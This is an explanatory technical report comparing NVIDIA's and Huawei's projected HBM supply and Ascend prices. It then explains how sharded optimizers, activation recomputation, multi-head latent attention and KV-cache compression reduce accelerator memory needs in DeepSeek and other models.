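Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA could have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Usable HBM is what ends up in finished chips, after losses in making the stacks and packaging them with processors. For NVIDIA, Epoch AI counts the company's share of the world's HBM, which it puts at 52% in 2026 and 44% in 2028. For Huawei, it counts 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, plus everything XMC makes.

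The comparison covers two companies and counts only domestic HBM for Huawei. It excludes the stockpile, smuggled stacks and the memory in the 950PR, as well as HBM that goes to other Chinese designers or arrives inside NVIDIA's chips. Adding the stockpiled and smuggled memory from the table would raise Huawei's 2026 total from about 23 million to 86 million GB and narrow the gap to about 20-fold. The larger gap, based on domestic HBM alone, better shows what Huawei faces once its old stacks are gone.

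The forecast for 2028 assumes that CXMT more than triples its HBM wafers in two years and improves its yields. Even then, Huawei would catch up less in computing power than in memory, because NVIDIA's chips will have about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2028, up from 2.7 times in 2026. Epoch AI therefore expects the gap in total computing power produced, counting only Huawei chips with domestic HBM, to shrink from nearly 200-fold to about 100-fold. The gap in the total memory bandwidth of those chips would shrink from 71-fold to 32-fold.

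These are median estimates, and Epoch AI is particularly unsure how much memory NVIDIA's 2028 chips will have. Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, NVIDIA's computing output is more than 20 times Huawei's domestically supplied output. With every source of memory included, Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of NVIDIA's 23 million, or 6% at the upper end of the range.

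### Prices of Ascend boards

The shortage also raised prices. In September 2026, Reuters reported the figures below, citing people familiar with the market. The 950DT was not yet on sale, so its figure is the price Huawei was quoting to customers.

| Board | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | about 90,000 yuan in January | over 110,000 yuan | over 20% |
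| Ascend 950PR | about 60,000 yuan in January | over 80,000 yuan | over 30% |
| Ascend 950DT | varied by contract in July | over 250,000 yuan | 20–50% |

Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20–30% over the same two months as the 950DT's price increase, and the smaller designers MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by similar amounts. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, which is a large share of an accelerator's total cost.

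American controls are only part of the explanation, because memory was scarce worldwide. The price of the 950PR rose by about a third even though, if Epoch AI is right, it contains no conventional HBM. Ordinary DRAM had also become much more expensive. According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT's average selling price more than quadrupled over the three quarters up to March 2026, with successive rises of 63%, 68% and 57%.

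At its new price of 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), the 950DT offers a little more than half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as NVIDIA's B300 does at $40,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which the two chips would offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

Demand is still high. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

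The shortage is also affecting Huawei's next generation of chips. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM. Huawei's researchers plan to present a custom design, with a connection twice as wide as HBM4's, in February 2027.

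## How do sharded optimizers and activation recomputation reduce training memory?

Labs train large models on hundreds or thousands of accelerators. In the simplest arrangement, every accelerator holds the same weights, gradients and optimizer values, so duplicates fill most of the HBM. Sharding removes these duplicates by giving each accelerator only part of the values. Activation recomputation saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Both methods are older than the US restrictions, and researchers at Microsoft and NVIDIA developed widely used versions of them. Chinese labs have since adapted them to newer models.

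### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Mixed-precision training, which combines 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter with the Adam optimizer. The weights and gradients take 4 bytes, and the optimizer values, including the 32-bit copy of the weights, take the other 12. GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, therefore needs at least 24 GB for training, although its weights take only 3 GB (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019, *ZeRO*).

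The total number of bytes per parameter depends on the number formats. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) uses 14 bytes, with 32-bit gradients and 16-bit values for both of Adam's averages. DeepSeek also kept the averages in 16 bits when it trained V3, its 671-billion-parameter model.

### The three stages of ZeRO

In data-parallel training, each accelerator has a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The accelerators then average their gradients so every copy receives the same update. Adding accelerators speeds up training but does not make room for a larger model. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that 32 GB accelerators ran out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters, regardless of how many were used.

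The Zero Redundancy Optimizer (ZeRO) divides the stored values among the accelerators in up to three stages. In the table, P is the number of parameters and N is the number of accelerators. The example is a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 accelerators.

| Stage | What the accelerators divide | Bytes on each | Example | Values each sends per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 16P | 120 GB | 2P |
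| 1 | Optimizer values | 4P + 12P/N | 31.4 GB | 2P |
| 2 | Optimizer values and gradients | 2P + 14P/N | 16.6 GB | 2P |
| 3 | Optimizer values, gradients and weights | 16P/N | 1.9 GB | 3P |

The first two stages add no network traffic because accelerators in ordinary data-parallel training already exchange gradients in two steps. They first add up the gradients, so that each holds the totals for one portion of the model. They then share these totals until each has the full set. Each step moves about P values per accelerator.

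With optimizer sharding, each accelerator uses its gradient totals to update its own portion of the weights. The accelerators then exchange the new weights instead of the totals, which creates the same amount of traffic. If they shard the gradients too, each accelerator frees the memory for gradients outside its portion as soon as it has passed them on.

Sharding the weights does add traffic. Each accelerator no longer stores most of the weights, so it must collect each layer's weights just before using them and discard them afterwards. It does this once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, which moves 2P values. Adding up the gradients moves another P, for a total of 3P, which is 50% more than in ordinary training.

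Rajbhandari and colleagues tested the first two stages on up to 400 NVIDIA V100 accelerators. With a 60-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of accelerators more than doubled the training speed, because each one stored fewer values and could process a larger batch. They had not yet built the third stage, but they calculated that it would let 1,024 accelerators hold a trillion-parameter model.

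Optimizer sharding has since become a default choice in Megatron, NVIDIA's training software, according to *Canzona* (2026). The Chinese company Zhipu also shards gradients, as *GLM-5* (2026) describes. Each accelerator handles several groups of layers and would normally store full gradients for every group. Zhipu instead stores only a shard of each group's gradients, plus two full-sized buffers that the groups take turns using.

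### A model with 671 billion parameters

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs

671 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 10.7 TB

for its training values. Even with perfect sharding, that would fill at least 84 accelerators with 128 GB each, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, or 168 with 64 GB, such as the 910B. These minimums leave no room for activations or temporary buffers. They also assume that software can use every gigabyte, but memory becomes fragmented as programs reserve and release it. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues ran out of usable memory with more than 30% still free.

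Sharding only the optimizer values and gradients would still leave all the 16-bit weights on each accelerator. These take up 1,342 GB, about ten times the capacity of a 910C. Sharding the weights as well would solve the capacity problem, but each accelerator would then have to move about 4 TB per step. This would take 80 seconds at 50 GB per second, the speed of the links between servers in DeepSeek's V3 cluster.

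Labs therefore usually divide the model first. In pipeline parallelism, each group of accelerators handles a few consecutive layers. In expert parallelism, different accelerators hold different experts. Zhang and Su, of the Chinese company Baichuan, calculated the effect on memory for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 accelerators. They divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages, divided the experts in each layer among eight accelerators, and split some attention weights in two. DeepSeek's actual set-up also used 16 pipeline stages but differed in other ways.

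With this division, the fullest accelerators each handle 6.25 billion parameters. The table gives their memory use at 14 bytes per parameter.

| Values sharded with ZeRO | Memory per accelerator |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5 GiB |
| Optimizer values | 40.5 GiB |
| Optimizer values and gradients | 19.9 GiB |
| Optimizer values, gradients and weights | 9.7 GiB |

The full version of ZeRO cuts memory by a factor of about eight, even though 32 groups of accelerators process data in parallel. Experts make up 93% of the parameters on each accelerator, and the cluster holds only eight copies of each expert. Sharding saves memory by removing duplicates, so it can cut the memory for each expert's training values by a factor of eight at most.

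Across the whole cluster, sharding can bring the memory used for training values close to the size of one copy, but not below it. One copy takes 9.4 TB at 14 bytes per parameter. If all 1,024 accelerators held as much as the fullest ones, the total would be about 90 TB without ZeRO and 10.6 TB with all three stages. Going below 9.4 TB requires storing fewer bytes per parameter or training a smaller model.

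One copy does not take much memory by a large lab's standards. The 10.7 TB would fit on 135 H100s, but training the model on them would take almost two years. Training requires about six operations per token for every active parameter, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. The estimate assumes that the H100s run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, which *Dion3* (2026) describes as typical for large mixture-of-experts models on H100s. A lab that wants to finish within a few months needs many more accelerators to do the arithmetic, and together they have far more memory than one copy requires.

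### Recomputing activations

Activations are harder to fit in memory because they grow with the amount of text being processed. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, goes through the layers in reverse, so activations from the first layers stay in memory longest.

With full recomputation, the accelerator saves only the input to each layer and discards the other activations. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the accelerator recomputes that layer's activations from the saved input, computes the gradients and frees the memory. It therefore holds the complete activations of at most one layer at a time.

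Full activation recomputation repeats nearly the whole forward pass. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. A second forward pass therefore raises the total from six to eight, an increase of one-third.

Much of this extra work is avoidable, as Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, showed. They estimated the activation memory of one layer as

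activation memory in bytes = s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h)

where s is the number of tokens in each sequence, b is the number of sequences the accelerator processes together, h is the length of the vector that represents each token, and a is the number of attention heads. The second term inside the brackets, 5as/h, comes from comparing every token with every other token. The resulting scores take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. In selective recomputation, the accelerator discards only these results and keeps the activations behind the 34, most of which are expensive to recompute.

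OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers, 96 heads (a) and vectors of 12,288 numbers (h). For sequences of 2,048 tokens (s), 5as/h is 80, so the attention scores and related values account for 80/114, or 70%, of the activation memory. The table gives the totals for one sequence.

| Method | Bytes per layer | All 96 layers | Extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all activations | sbh(34 + 5as/h) | 275 GB | None |
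| Selective recomputation | 34sbh | 82 GB | 2.7% |
| Full recomputation | 2sbh | 4.8 GB | About 33% |

Full recomputation also needs 2.9 GB of temporary space for the layer it is working on.

Pipeline parallelism does little to reduce these totals. In an eight-stage pipeline, the first stage has an eighth of the layers, but it has to start eight batches before the first one comes back, so it stores as many activations as a single accelerator running all the layers on one batch. Splitting the calculations within each layer works better. If eight accelerators share each layer, selective recomputation leaves about 10 GB of activations on each accelerator.

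Korthikanti and colleagues also measured how much time recomputation adds on NVIDIA A100s. For one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, full recomputation increased the combined time of the forward and backward passes by 39%, from 19.6 to 27.2 milliseconds. Selective recomputation increased it by 7%, or by 4% when combined with splitting some of the remaining activations across accelerators. For models with 530 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the combined method added 2%, compared with 36% for full recomputation.

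Current attention software usually calculates the scores in small blocks and recalculates them on the backward pass, so this form of selective recomputation is now built in. Labs still have to decide what to do with the remaining activations. Zhang and Su's formulas for DeepSeek-V3 give 24.7 GB of activations per accelerator for one sequence of 4,096 tokens. Attention scores and related values account for 21.5 GB of that, which leaves 3.2 GB. Full recomputation reduces the total to about 0.24 GB.

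The difference matters because an accelerator in the second pipeline stage may have 15 sequences in progress. The next table combines the activations for those sequences with the training values calculated earlier, assuming that the software does not store attention scores.

| Set-up | Training values | Activations | Total per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded optimizer, no further recomputation | 43 GB | 48 GB | 91 GB |
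| Sharded optimizer and gradients, no further recomputation | 21 GB | 48 GB | 69 GB |
| Sharded optimizer, full recomputation | 43 GB | 4 GB | 47 GB |

The first set-up would fit on an Ascend 910C but not on an 80 GB H100. Sharding the gradients would bring the total below 80 GB without any extra arithmetic, although fragmentation, which Zhang and Su put at 5–30% of allocated memory, could use up the remaining space. Only the version with full recomputation would fit on a 64 GB 910B. For V3, DeepSeek recomputed only the normalization steps, some low-compute operations within the experts and the step that expands the compressed vectors used in attention.

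### How DeepSeek trained V4

DeepSeek trained most of the 1.6 trillion parameters in its larger V4 model with an optimizer called Muon, which keeps one running average per weight instead of Adam's two. If the other training values stay in the same formats, this reduces the memory they all need from 16 bytes per parameter to 12. One copy of V4's training values would then take up about 19 TB, enough to fill 150 accelerators with 128 GB each.

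Muon is harder to shard than Adam. Adam updates each weight separately, so ZeRO can split a weight matrix at any point. Muon uses a series of matrix multiplications, called the Newton–Schulz iteration, to make the rows or columns of the update matrix nearly perpendicular to one another and similar in size. These multiplications require the complete matrix.

DeepSeek solves this by giving each accelerator whole matrices, as described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For the parts of the model outside the experts, an algorithm distributes the matrices so that every accelerator has a similar load and none has more than five. The loads are still slightly uneven, so DeepSeek pads the smaller ones to the size of the largest. The padding usually adds less than 10% to their memory use.

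DeepSeek also limits how many accelerators can share these matrices. If more are available, the additional groups repeat the same Muon calculations, which adds some arithmetic but reduces the total memory needed. The experts do not need such a limit, because there are so many that the software can spread them evenly with almost no padding. For the experts' gradients, DeepSeek halves the network traffic by sending 16-bit numbers, which each accelerator then adds up in 32 bits to avoid accumulating rounding errors.

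To reduce the memory used by activations, DeepSeek's programmers can mark individual tensors (the arrays of numbers that a model's operations produce) for recomputation. The software traces how the model calculated each marked tensor and repeats only the necessary operations just before the backward pass needs the result. Keeping or recomputing entire layers would be simpler, but it would either store large results that take little computation to reproduce or repeat heavy computation to save little memory.

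V4 needs this control partly because its design produces more activations. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its output to a single vector per token, called the residual stream. V4 uses hyper-connections, which replace this stream with several parallel ones and mix them between layers. In *mHC* (2025), a 27-billion-parameter test model with four streams scored higher than an ordinary model on all eight benchmarks. But with the extra streams, accelerators have to store more activations and read and write more data.

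To save memory, the training software discards most of the mixing results and recomputes them in blocks of consecutive layers. It keeps the output of each layer's attention or expert network, so it does not have to repeat that expensive work. Longer blocks mean fewer saved inputs but more temporary results during recomputation. *mHC* gives the best length as approximately

layers per block = √(nL/(n + 2))

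where n is the number of streams and L is the number of layers. With four streams and 60 layers, the best length is about six. The accelerator then needs room for 76 vectors per token at its peak instead of 360, not counting the layer outputs, which it keeps in either case. In practice, the blocks follow the boundaries between pipeline stages.

After these savings, hyper-connections add 6.7% to the time of a pipeline stage in V4. That increase covers the whole design, including the mixing itself, so recomputation accounts for only part of it. DeepSeek also reduced the overhead by combining several operations into single programs, which read and write HBM less often, and by sending data between pipeline stages while other calculations continue.

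### Can a lab short of arithmetic afford these methods?

Sharding the optimizer values and gradients is practical for almost any lab, since with Adam it adds no arithmetic or network traffic. Sharding the weights slows training more on a slow network. China Telecom limits this slowdown on its Ascend chips by sharding only within groups of closely connected accelerators, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026).

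The extra training time Muon needs depends on how well the software divides the work. *Dion3* analyses two idealized cases, in which the Newton–Schulz calculations take 2% and 17% of training time. *DMuon* (2026) describes a sharded version that assigns each calculation to only one accelerator and overlaps much of the work with the rest of training. On average, its step time was within 2% of that of AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

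Full recomputation takes a lot of extra computing power, which is a problem for a lab that is already short of it. If every step takes a third more arithmetic, the cluster loses a quarter of its useful output, so a lab with 10,000 accelerators would train no faster than one with 7,500 that had enough memory to keep its activations. Recomputation does not save memory bandwidth either, because the accelerators have to read the weights again for the repeated forward pass.

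More selective methods avoid most of this loss. China Telecom cut the time per training step from 28.9 to 26.9 seconds by keeping the results that take the most time to recompute per byte of memory. Zhipu reports almost no slowdown from combining fine-grained recomputation with moving activations to host memory.

Ascend chips may also need less recomputation than NVIDIA's. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 NVIDIA's chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's. An Ascend cluster with the same computing power as an NVIDIA cluster would therefore have 2.7 times as much memory, and could store more activations instead of recomputing them. The HBM shortage mainly limits how many accelerators Huawei can build, and saving memory on existing ones does not add computing power.

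Recomputation could allow more training with the same supply of HBM if Huawei put less of it on each new chip. An Ascend 910C with four stacks instead of eight would have 64 GB, so the same supply would be enough for twice as many chips. Even if full recomputation used a quarter of their computing capacity, their total training output would be 1.5 times as high, provided that Huawei had enough logic dies and packaging capacity. But each chip would also have half the memory bandwidth, which would slow some parts of training and make it much worse at generating text.

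## How does multi-head latent attention shrink the KV cache?

An accelerator rereads the KV cache for every token it generates, so a smaller cache saves memory capacity and bandwidth. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one short compressed vector per token instead of separate keys and values for every attention head. DeepSeek introduced MLA in its V2 model in 2024 and used it again in V3. Other Chinese developers have since adopted it in some or all attention layers of models such as Kimi K3 and LongCat-Flash, according to *NVFP4-MLA* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

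### Sharing keys and values among heads

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each and a head dimension of 128. With ordinary multi-head attention, it would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 4 MB per token across the whole model. A single text of 128K tokens would need 524 GB, which exceeds the combined memory of six H100s.

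Earlier methods shrank the cache by making heads share keys and values. In multi-query attention, all heads share a single set. This would make V3's cache 128 times smaller, but it lowers the model's quality. Grouped-query attention (GQA) is a compromise in which each group of heads shares one set. Llama-3-70B uses eight groups. Each head still computes its own attention scores, so sharing reduces the bytes an accelerator reads but not the arithmetic.

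Developers can also convert an existing model to share keys and values. *GQA* (2023) does this by averaging the matrices that produce the keys and values of different heads, then continuing training for a small fraction of the original steps.

### How MLA works

In each layer, MLA multiplies a token's internal vector, h, by a learned matrix to produce a shorter latent vector, c. In V3, this reduces 7,168 numbers to 512. Two more matrices for each head i can reconstruct that head's key and value:

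c = W_D h

k_i = W_K,i c

v_i = W_V,i c

Only c has to stay in the cache. Each head still has its own keys and values, unlike the heads in a GQA group, but the model computes them all from the same 512 numbers. This may work because much of what ordinary attention stores is redundant. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) cites earlier research in which a few directions captured almost all the variation in cached keys.

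Reconstructing every key and value at each decode step would save memory but waste computing power. It would take about 34 million operations per earlier token in each layer, 512 times as many as ordinary attention performs with the finished keys and values. MLA avoids this by changing the order of the multiplications. To score an earlier token, a head compares its query, q_i, with that token's key, and

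q_i · (W_K,i c) = (W_K,iᵀ q_i) · c

The accelerator can therefore transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored latent vector. Similarly, it can take the weighted average of the latent vectors first and then multiply by W_V,i, which gives the same result as averaging the full values. Engineers call this absorption because the query and output calculations absorb the reconstruction matrices. The accelerator never has to form the full keys and values during decode.

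Word order complicates this. Many models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation would come between the query and W_K,i, so the accelerator would need a differently transformed query for every earlier token. DeepSeek instead left the reconstructed keys unrotated and added a separate positional key, k_R, which has 64 numbers and serves all the heads. Each head compares it with its own positional query, q_R,i:

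score = [(W_K,iᵀ q_i) · c + q_R,i · k_R] ÷ √(128 + 64)

V3 therefore stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, for a total of

(512 + 64) numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 KB per token.

V3 compresses its queries too, but queries do not go into the cache. That compression saves activation memory during training.

Absorption is less useful in prefill, because transforming the queries and outputs for the whole prompt takes as much arithmetic as reconstructing all the keys and values. Comparing queries with the full keys and averaging the full values then takes only about 30% as many operations as using the longer latent vectors.

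### The size of the saving

The table compares MLA with three other designs for a model with V3's layers and heads. The last two columns cover one layer and count only the attention calculations and the bytes read from the cache.

| Attention | Cache per token | Cache for 128K tokens | Operations per cached token | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-head | 3,998 KB | 524 GB | 65,536 | 1 |
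| Grouped-query, eight groups | 250 KB | 33 GB | 65,536 | 16 |
| Multi-query | 31 KB | 4 GB | 65,536 | 128 |
| MLA | 70 KB | 9 GB | 278,528 | 242 |

MLA's cache is 57 times smaller than ordinary attention's, but a large model without MLA would more realistically use grouped-query attention (GQA). MLA's cache is 3.6 times smaller than that of GQA with eight groups. An accelerator with 64 GB free for caches could hold six 128K-token texts with MLA but only one with GQA.

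DeepSeek's own comparison, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), shows a larger difference. It gives a KV cache of 328 KB per token for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which is 4.7 and 7.3 times as much as V3. Both models use GQA with eight groups, but they also have more layers than V3 (80 and 126). Per layer, their caches are again 3.6 times as large as V3's.

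MLA makes the cache smaller, but as Singh points out, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. In V3, the cache for a text of one million tokens would still take up 70 GB, which is one reason DeepSeek changed its attention mechanism again for V4.

### More arithmetic for each byte

MLA's smaller cache comes at the cost of more arithmetic. After absorption, each head compares vectors of 576 numbers and averages vectors of 512, whereas a GQA head uses 128 for each. That is 1,088 numbers instead of 256, or 4.25 times as much arithmetic. Ni and colleagues combine this with the 3.56-fold reduction in cache reads to get the difference in arithmetic intensity:

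4.25 × 3.56 ≈ 15.1

An accelerator reaches MLA's 242 operations per byte only when it serves many users at once, because it also has to read the attention weights. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (Geens and Verhelst, 2025) counts 174 million weights per layer, excluding the positional parts. At two bytes each, they take as much memory as the layer's cache for about 300,000 tokens, so with a single user, most of what the accelerator reads is usually weights.

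Geens and Verhelst modelled this single-user case on hypothetical hardware with a bandwidth of 400 GB per second. Ordinary attention slowed sharply as the cache grew, while MLA's speed was much more stable. On most of the hardware, they also found it faster to multiply the query and key matrices together at every step than to store the merged matrix, which is three times as large, and read it from memory.

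But their speed comparison left out a method that needs less computation. DeepSeek's official code applies the two matrices to the query one after the other, as *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes. For one new token, this takes about 262,000 multiplications per head, compared with about 100 million to form the merged matrix.

### Which chips benefit

When a chip serves many users and its ridge point is above 242, bandwidth limits both designs, and MLA is 3.6 times as fast as GQA with eight groups. Below 242, arithmetic limits MLA and its advantage shrinks. The two designs are equally fast at a ridge point of

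278,528 operations ÷ 4,096 bytes = 68 operations per byte,

where 4,096 bytes is the GQA cache for one token in one layer. On a chip with a lower ridge point, GQA is faster.

Two of NVIDIA's chips for the Chinese market fall on opposite sides of this line. The H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3, has a ridge point of 295, the same as the H100. The H20 has high bandwidth but modest arithmetic speed, so its ridge point is only 37. The next table gives the minimum time that attention adds to each generated token at a context of 128K, assuming both chips run at their peak 16-bit speeds.

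| Accelerator | GQA, eight groups | MLA |
|---|---|---|
| H800 | 9.8 ms | 2.7 ms |
| H20 | 8.2 ms | 15.0 ms |

Measurements show the same reversal. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) presents a form of attention that can run the same weights either from the compressed latent vectors or as GQA with eight groups. The latent version was 3.5 times as fast as the GQA version on one H800, but less than half as fast on one H20-3e, a version of the H20 with even more bandwidth.

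For Huawei's chips, two papers reach different conclusions. *AMLA* (2025) describes MLA as particularly well suited to the Ascend 910, because the chip has a lot of arithmetic speed for its bandwidth. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, calls MLA unfriendly to any of the chips it considered other than the H800. It estimates the cost of attention per million generated tokens at a context of 32K:

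| Model | H800 | H20 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (MLA) | $0.197 | $0.460 | $0.407 |
| Qwen3 235B (GQA) | $0.527 | $0.185 | $0.376 |
| Step-3 | $0.176 | $0.114 | $0.133 |

Much of the disagreement comes from StepFun's assumptions. StepFun assumes that the cache is stored in 8 bits but that the 910B calculates in 16 bits, which halves the data read without reducing the arithmetic and raises MLA's intensity to about 500 operations per byte. It also compares V3 with a Qwen model that does only about a sixth as much attention arithmetic. With a 16-bit cache and the same number of heads, MLA would still be limited by arithmetic on the slowest Ascend 910B, whose ridge point StepFun puts at 175 operations per byte, but even there it would be about 2.6 times as fast as eight-group GQA.

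The dollar figures are also theoretical. They assume every chip runs at its peak speed, and StepFun had to estimate the 910B's rental price. StepFun's own model does well partly because 64 query heads share one key and one value of 256 numbers each. As a result, it reads slightly less cache than V3 and does less than a quarter of the attention arithmetic.

MLA's high intensity also reduces the benefit of multi-token prediction, in which a model drafts several tokens and then checks them together. The accelerator reads the cache once for all of them, which helps if bandwidth is the limit. In Meng and Pan's tests on one H800, checking two tokens at a time nearly doubled the speed of the GQA version but made the latent version only 4% faster. Ni and colleagues calculate an intensity of 1,934 operations per byte with an 8-bit cache and three drafted tokens, about twice the ridge point of NVIDIA's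 Rubin chip. At that intensity, compressing the cache further saves capacity but does not make attention faster unless the arithmetic also speeds up.

### Effects on quality

DeepSeek tested MLA while developing V2 by training comparable models with different kinds of attention. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that multi-query and grouped-query attention performed worse than ordinary attention, while MLA performed better than ordinary attention with a much smaller cache. DeepSeek's later V3 report claims only that MLA performs comparably to ordinary attention.

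Later comparisons of MLA and GQA by other researchers gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained models with 2.9 billion parameters and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. MLA scored 13.73 and GQA 14.14. MLA also averaged 58.8% on common-sense reasoning tests, compared with 57.9% for GQA. But in Zadouri and colleagues' experiments on models with 1.47 billion parameters, GQA had slightly lower perplexity, at 10.20 to MLA's 10.25.

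All of these models are more than 200 times smaller than V3. Their results suggest that MLA at least roughly matches GQA while using less memory, but they are weak evidence that MLA produces better models.

### Converting existing models

A lab that already has a GQA model can convert it to MLA instead of training a new model. A 2025 method called TransMLA merges the keys and values of all the groups, separates the positional information, and compresses the rest by keeping the directions in which it varies most. It needs only a small sample of text to find these directions.

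Without further training, the loss in performance depends on how much the conversion compresses the cache. Meng and Pan used TransMLA as a baseline and measured average scores on eight tests. For Llama-3-8B, the conversion cut the cache by 72% and the average score fell from 69.0% to 56.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which had a smaller cache to begin with, it cut the cache by 44% and the score fell from 70.4% to 67.3%.

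More training can recover most of the lost performance. Meng and Pan's own version of the converted Llama model returned to its original average score after about 30 billion tokens of training, but it still scored 57.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 62.1% before the conversion.

*MLAfication* (2026) reports that models converted to MLA achieved 1.2 to 3.1 times the throughput of GQA with 16-bit numbers, and up to 4.1 times with 8-bit numbers.

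### Splitting the heads across accelerators

Providers often divide a model's attention heads among several accelerators, an arrangement called tensor parallelism, to generate each user's text faster. With GQA, each accelerator stores only the keys and values that its own heads use. With MLA, every head needs the entire latent vector, so every accelerator has to store and read a full copy. Zadouri and colleagues give the number of copies as

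copies = accelerators × heads per shared set ÷ total heads, rounded up.

In a model with 128 heads and eight GQA groups, 16 heads share each set of keys and values, so eight accelerators can split a single copy of the cache between them. MLA's latent vector serves all 128 heads, so each accelerator needs its own copy. The table shows how many bytes each accelerator stores per token in one layer.

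| Accelerators sharing the heads | GQA, eight groups | MLA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 1,152 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 1,152 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 1,152 |
| 8 | 512 | 1,152 |

MLA's advantage has disappeared by the time four accelerators share the heads, which is the arrangement DeepSeek described for serving V3 in 2024.

A provider can avoid the duplication by having each accelerator handle all the heads for its own group of users. Each accelerator must then hold all of V3's attention weights, at least 21 GB in 16-bit numbers, and the provider needs enough users to keep every accelerator busy. In Ni and colleagues' tests on Rubin chips, this arrangement gave the highest total output at speeds of up to about 250 tokens per second per user, and splitting the heads worked better only at higher speeds. Duplication is therefore mainly a problem for providers that want very fast responses or have few users.

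Splitting the heads across chips can also waste arithmetic. *FlashMLA-ETAP* (2025) describes eight H20s sharing V3's 128 heads, 16 each. That is fewer than the smallest block a chip's matrix units can process, so the software pads the rest of the block and uses at most a quarter of the chip's arithmetic speed. The proposed solution swaps the two sides of the multiplication so that the many cached tokens, rather than the heads, fill the block.

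Several newer designs make the latent vector divisible. Zadouri and colleagues' grouped latent attention splits it into two halves and assigns half of the heads to each. Two accelerators can then store one half each, although the small positional key isn't split. In their 1.47-billion-parameter model, grouped latent attention slightly outperformed MLA, with a perplexity of 10.21 compared with 10.25 and an average test score of 60.0% compared with 59.1%. It also delivered up to twice the throughput in serving tests.

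Liu and colleagues divide the latent vector into four blocks. Every head runs attention separately on each block and adds up the four results, so four accelerators can each handle one block. Each accelerator reads 192 numbers per token, including the positional key, instead of 576. A 2.9-billion-parameter model using this method had a perplexity of 13.67, slightly better than with MLA. Decoding was 2.8 times as fast as with MLA, but only 1.05 to 1.26 times as fast as with GQA.

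Meng and Pan's design lets providers choose a version to suit their hardware. Heads in the same group share reconstruction matrices, so software can store either the latent vectors or a set of keys and values for each group. The latent version was faster on a single H800, but the grouped version was 1.8 times as fast in a simulation that split the heads among eight H800s and left out the time the chips would spend communicating.

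They also converted DeepSeek-V3.1, a later model with the same architecture as V3, and ran it on eight H20-3e accelerators. With prompts of 16,000 tokens and 40 requests at a time, switching from the latent version to the grouped one raised output from 143 to 193 tokens per second and reduced the cache on each accelerator by 44%. Using the freed memory to handle 72 requests at a time brought output to 215 tokens per second, 50% more than the latent version.

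The conversion barely changed the model's average score on eight tests, which fell from 77.84% to 77.79%. But the model's perplexity almost doubled, from 3.21 to 6.05, which means it became worse at predicting text in a way those tests did not detect.

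## How much further has KV-cache compression gone, and what does it cost?

Even with MLA, DeepSeek-V3 needs a 70 GB cache for a one-million-token text. Developers have since found ways to reduce almost every factor that determines the cache's size. DeepSeek builds these into its models during training. Other methods work on finished models, which is much cheaper but has sometimes greatly reduced accuracy.

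### What each method removes

| Method | What changes | Memory needed | Data read per new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Each number has fewer bits | Less | Less |
| Eviction | Some tokens lose their entries | Less | Less |
| Merging | Several tokens share one entry | Less | Less |
| Cross-layer reuse | Several layers share one cache | Less | About the same |
| Sparse attention | Each new token reads only selected entries | Slightly more | Less |

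Cross-layer reuse saves little bandwidth because each layer has its own queries and has to read the shared entries again. Sparse attention saves bandwidth by reading only selected tokens at each step, but the accelerator still keeps all earlier tokens because any of them might be useful later. Singh notes that sparse attention therefore doesn't reduce the memory capacity needed.

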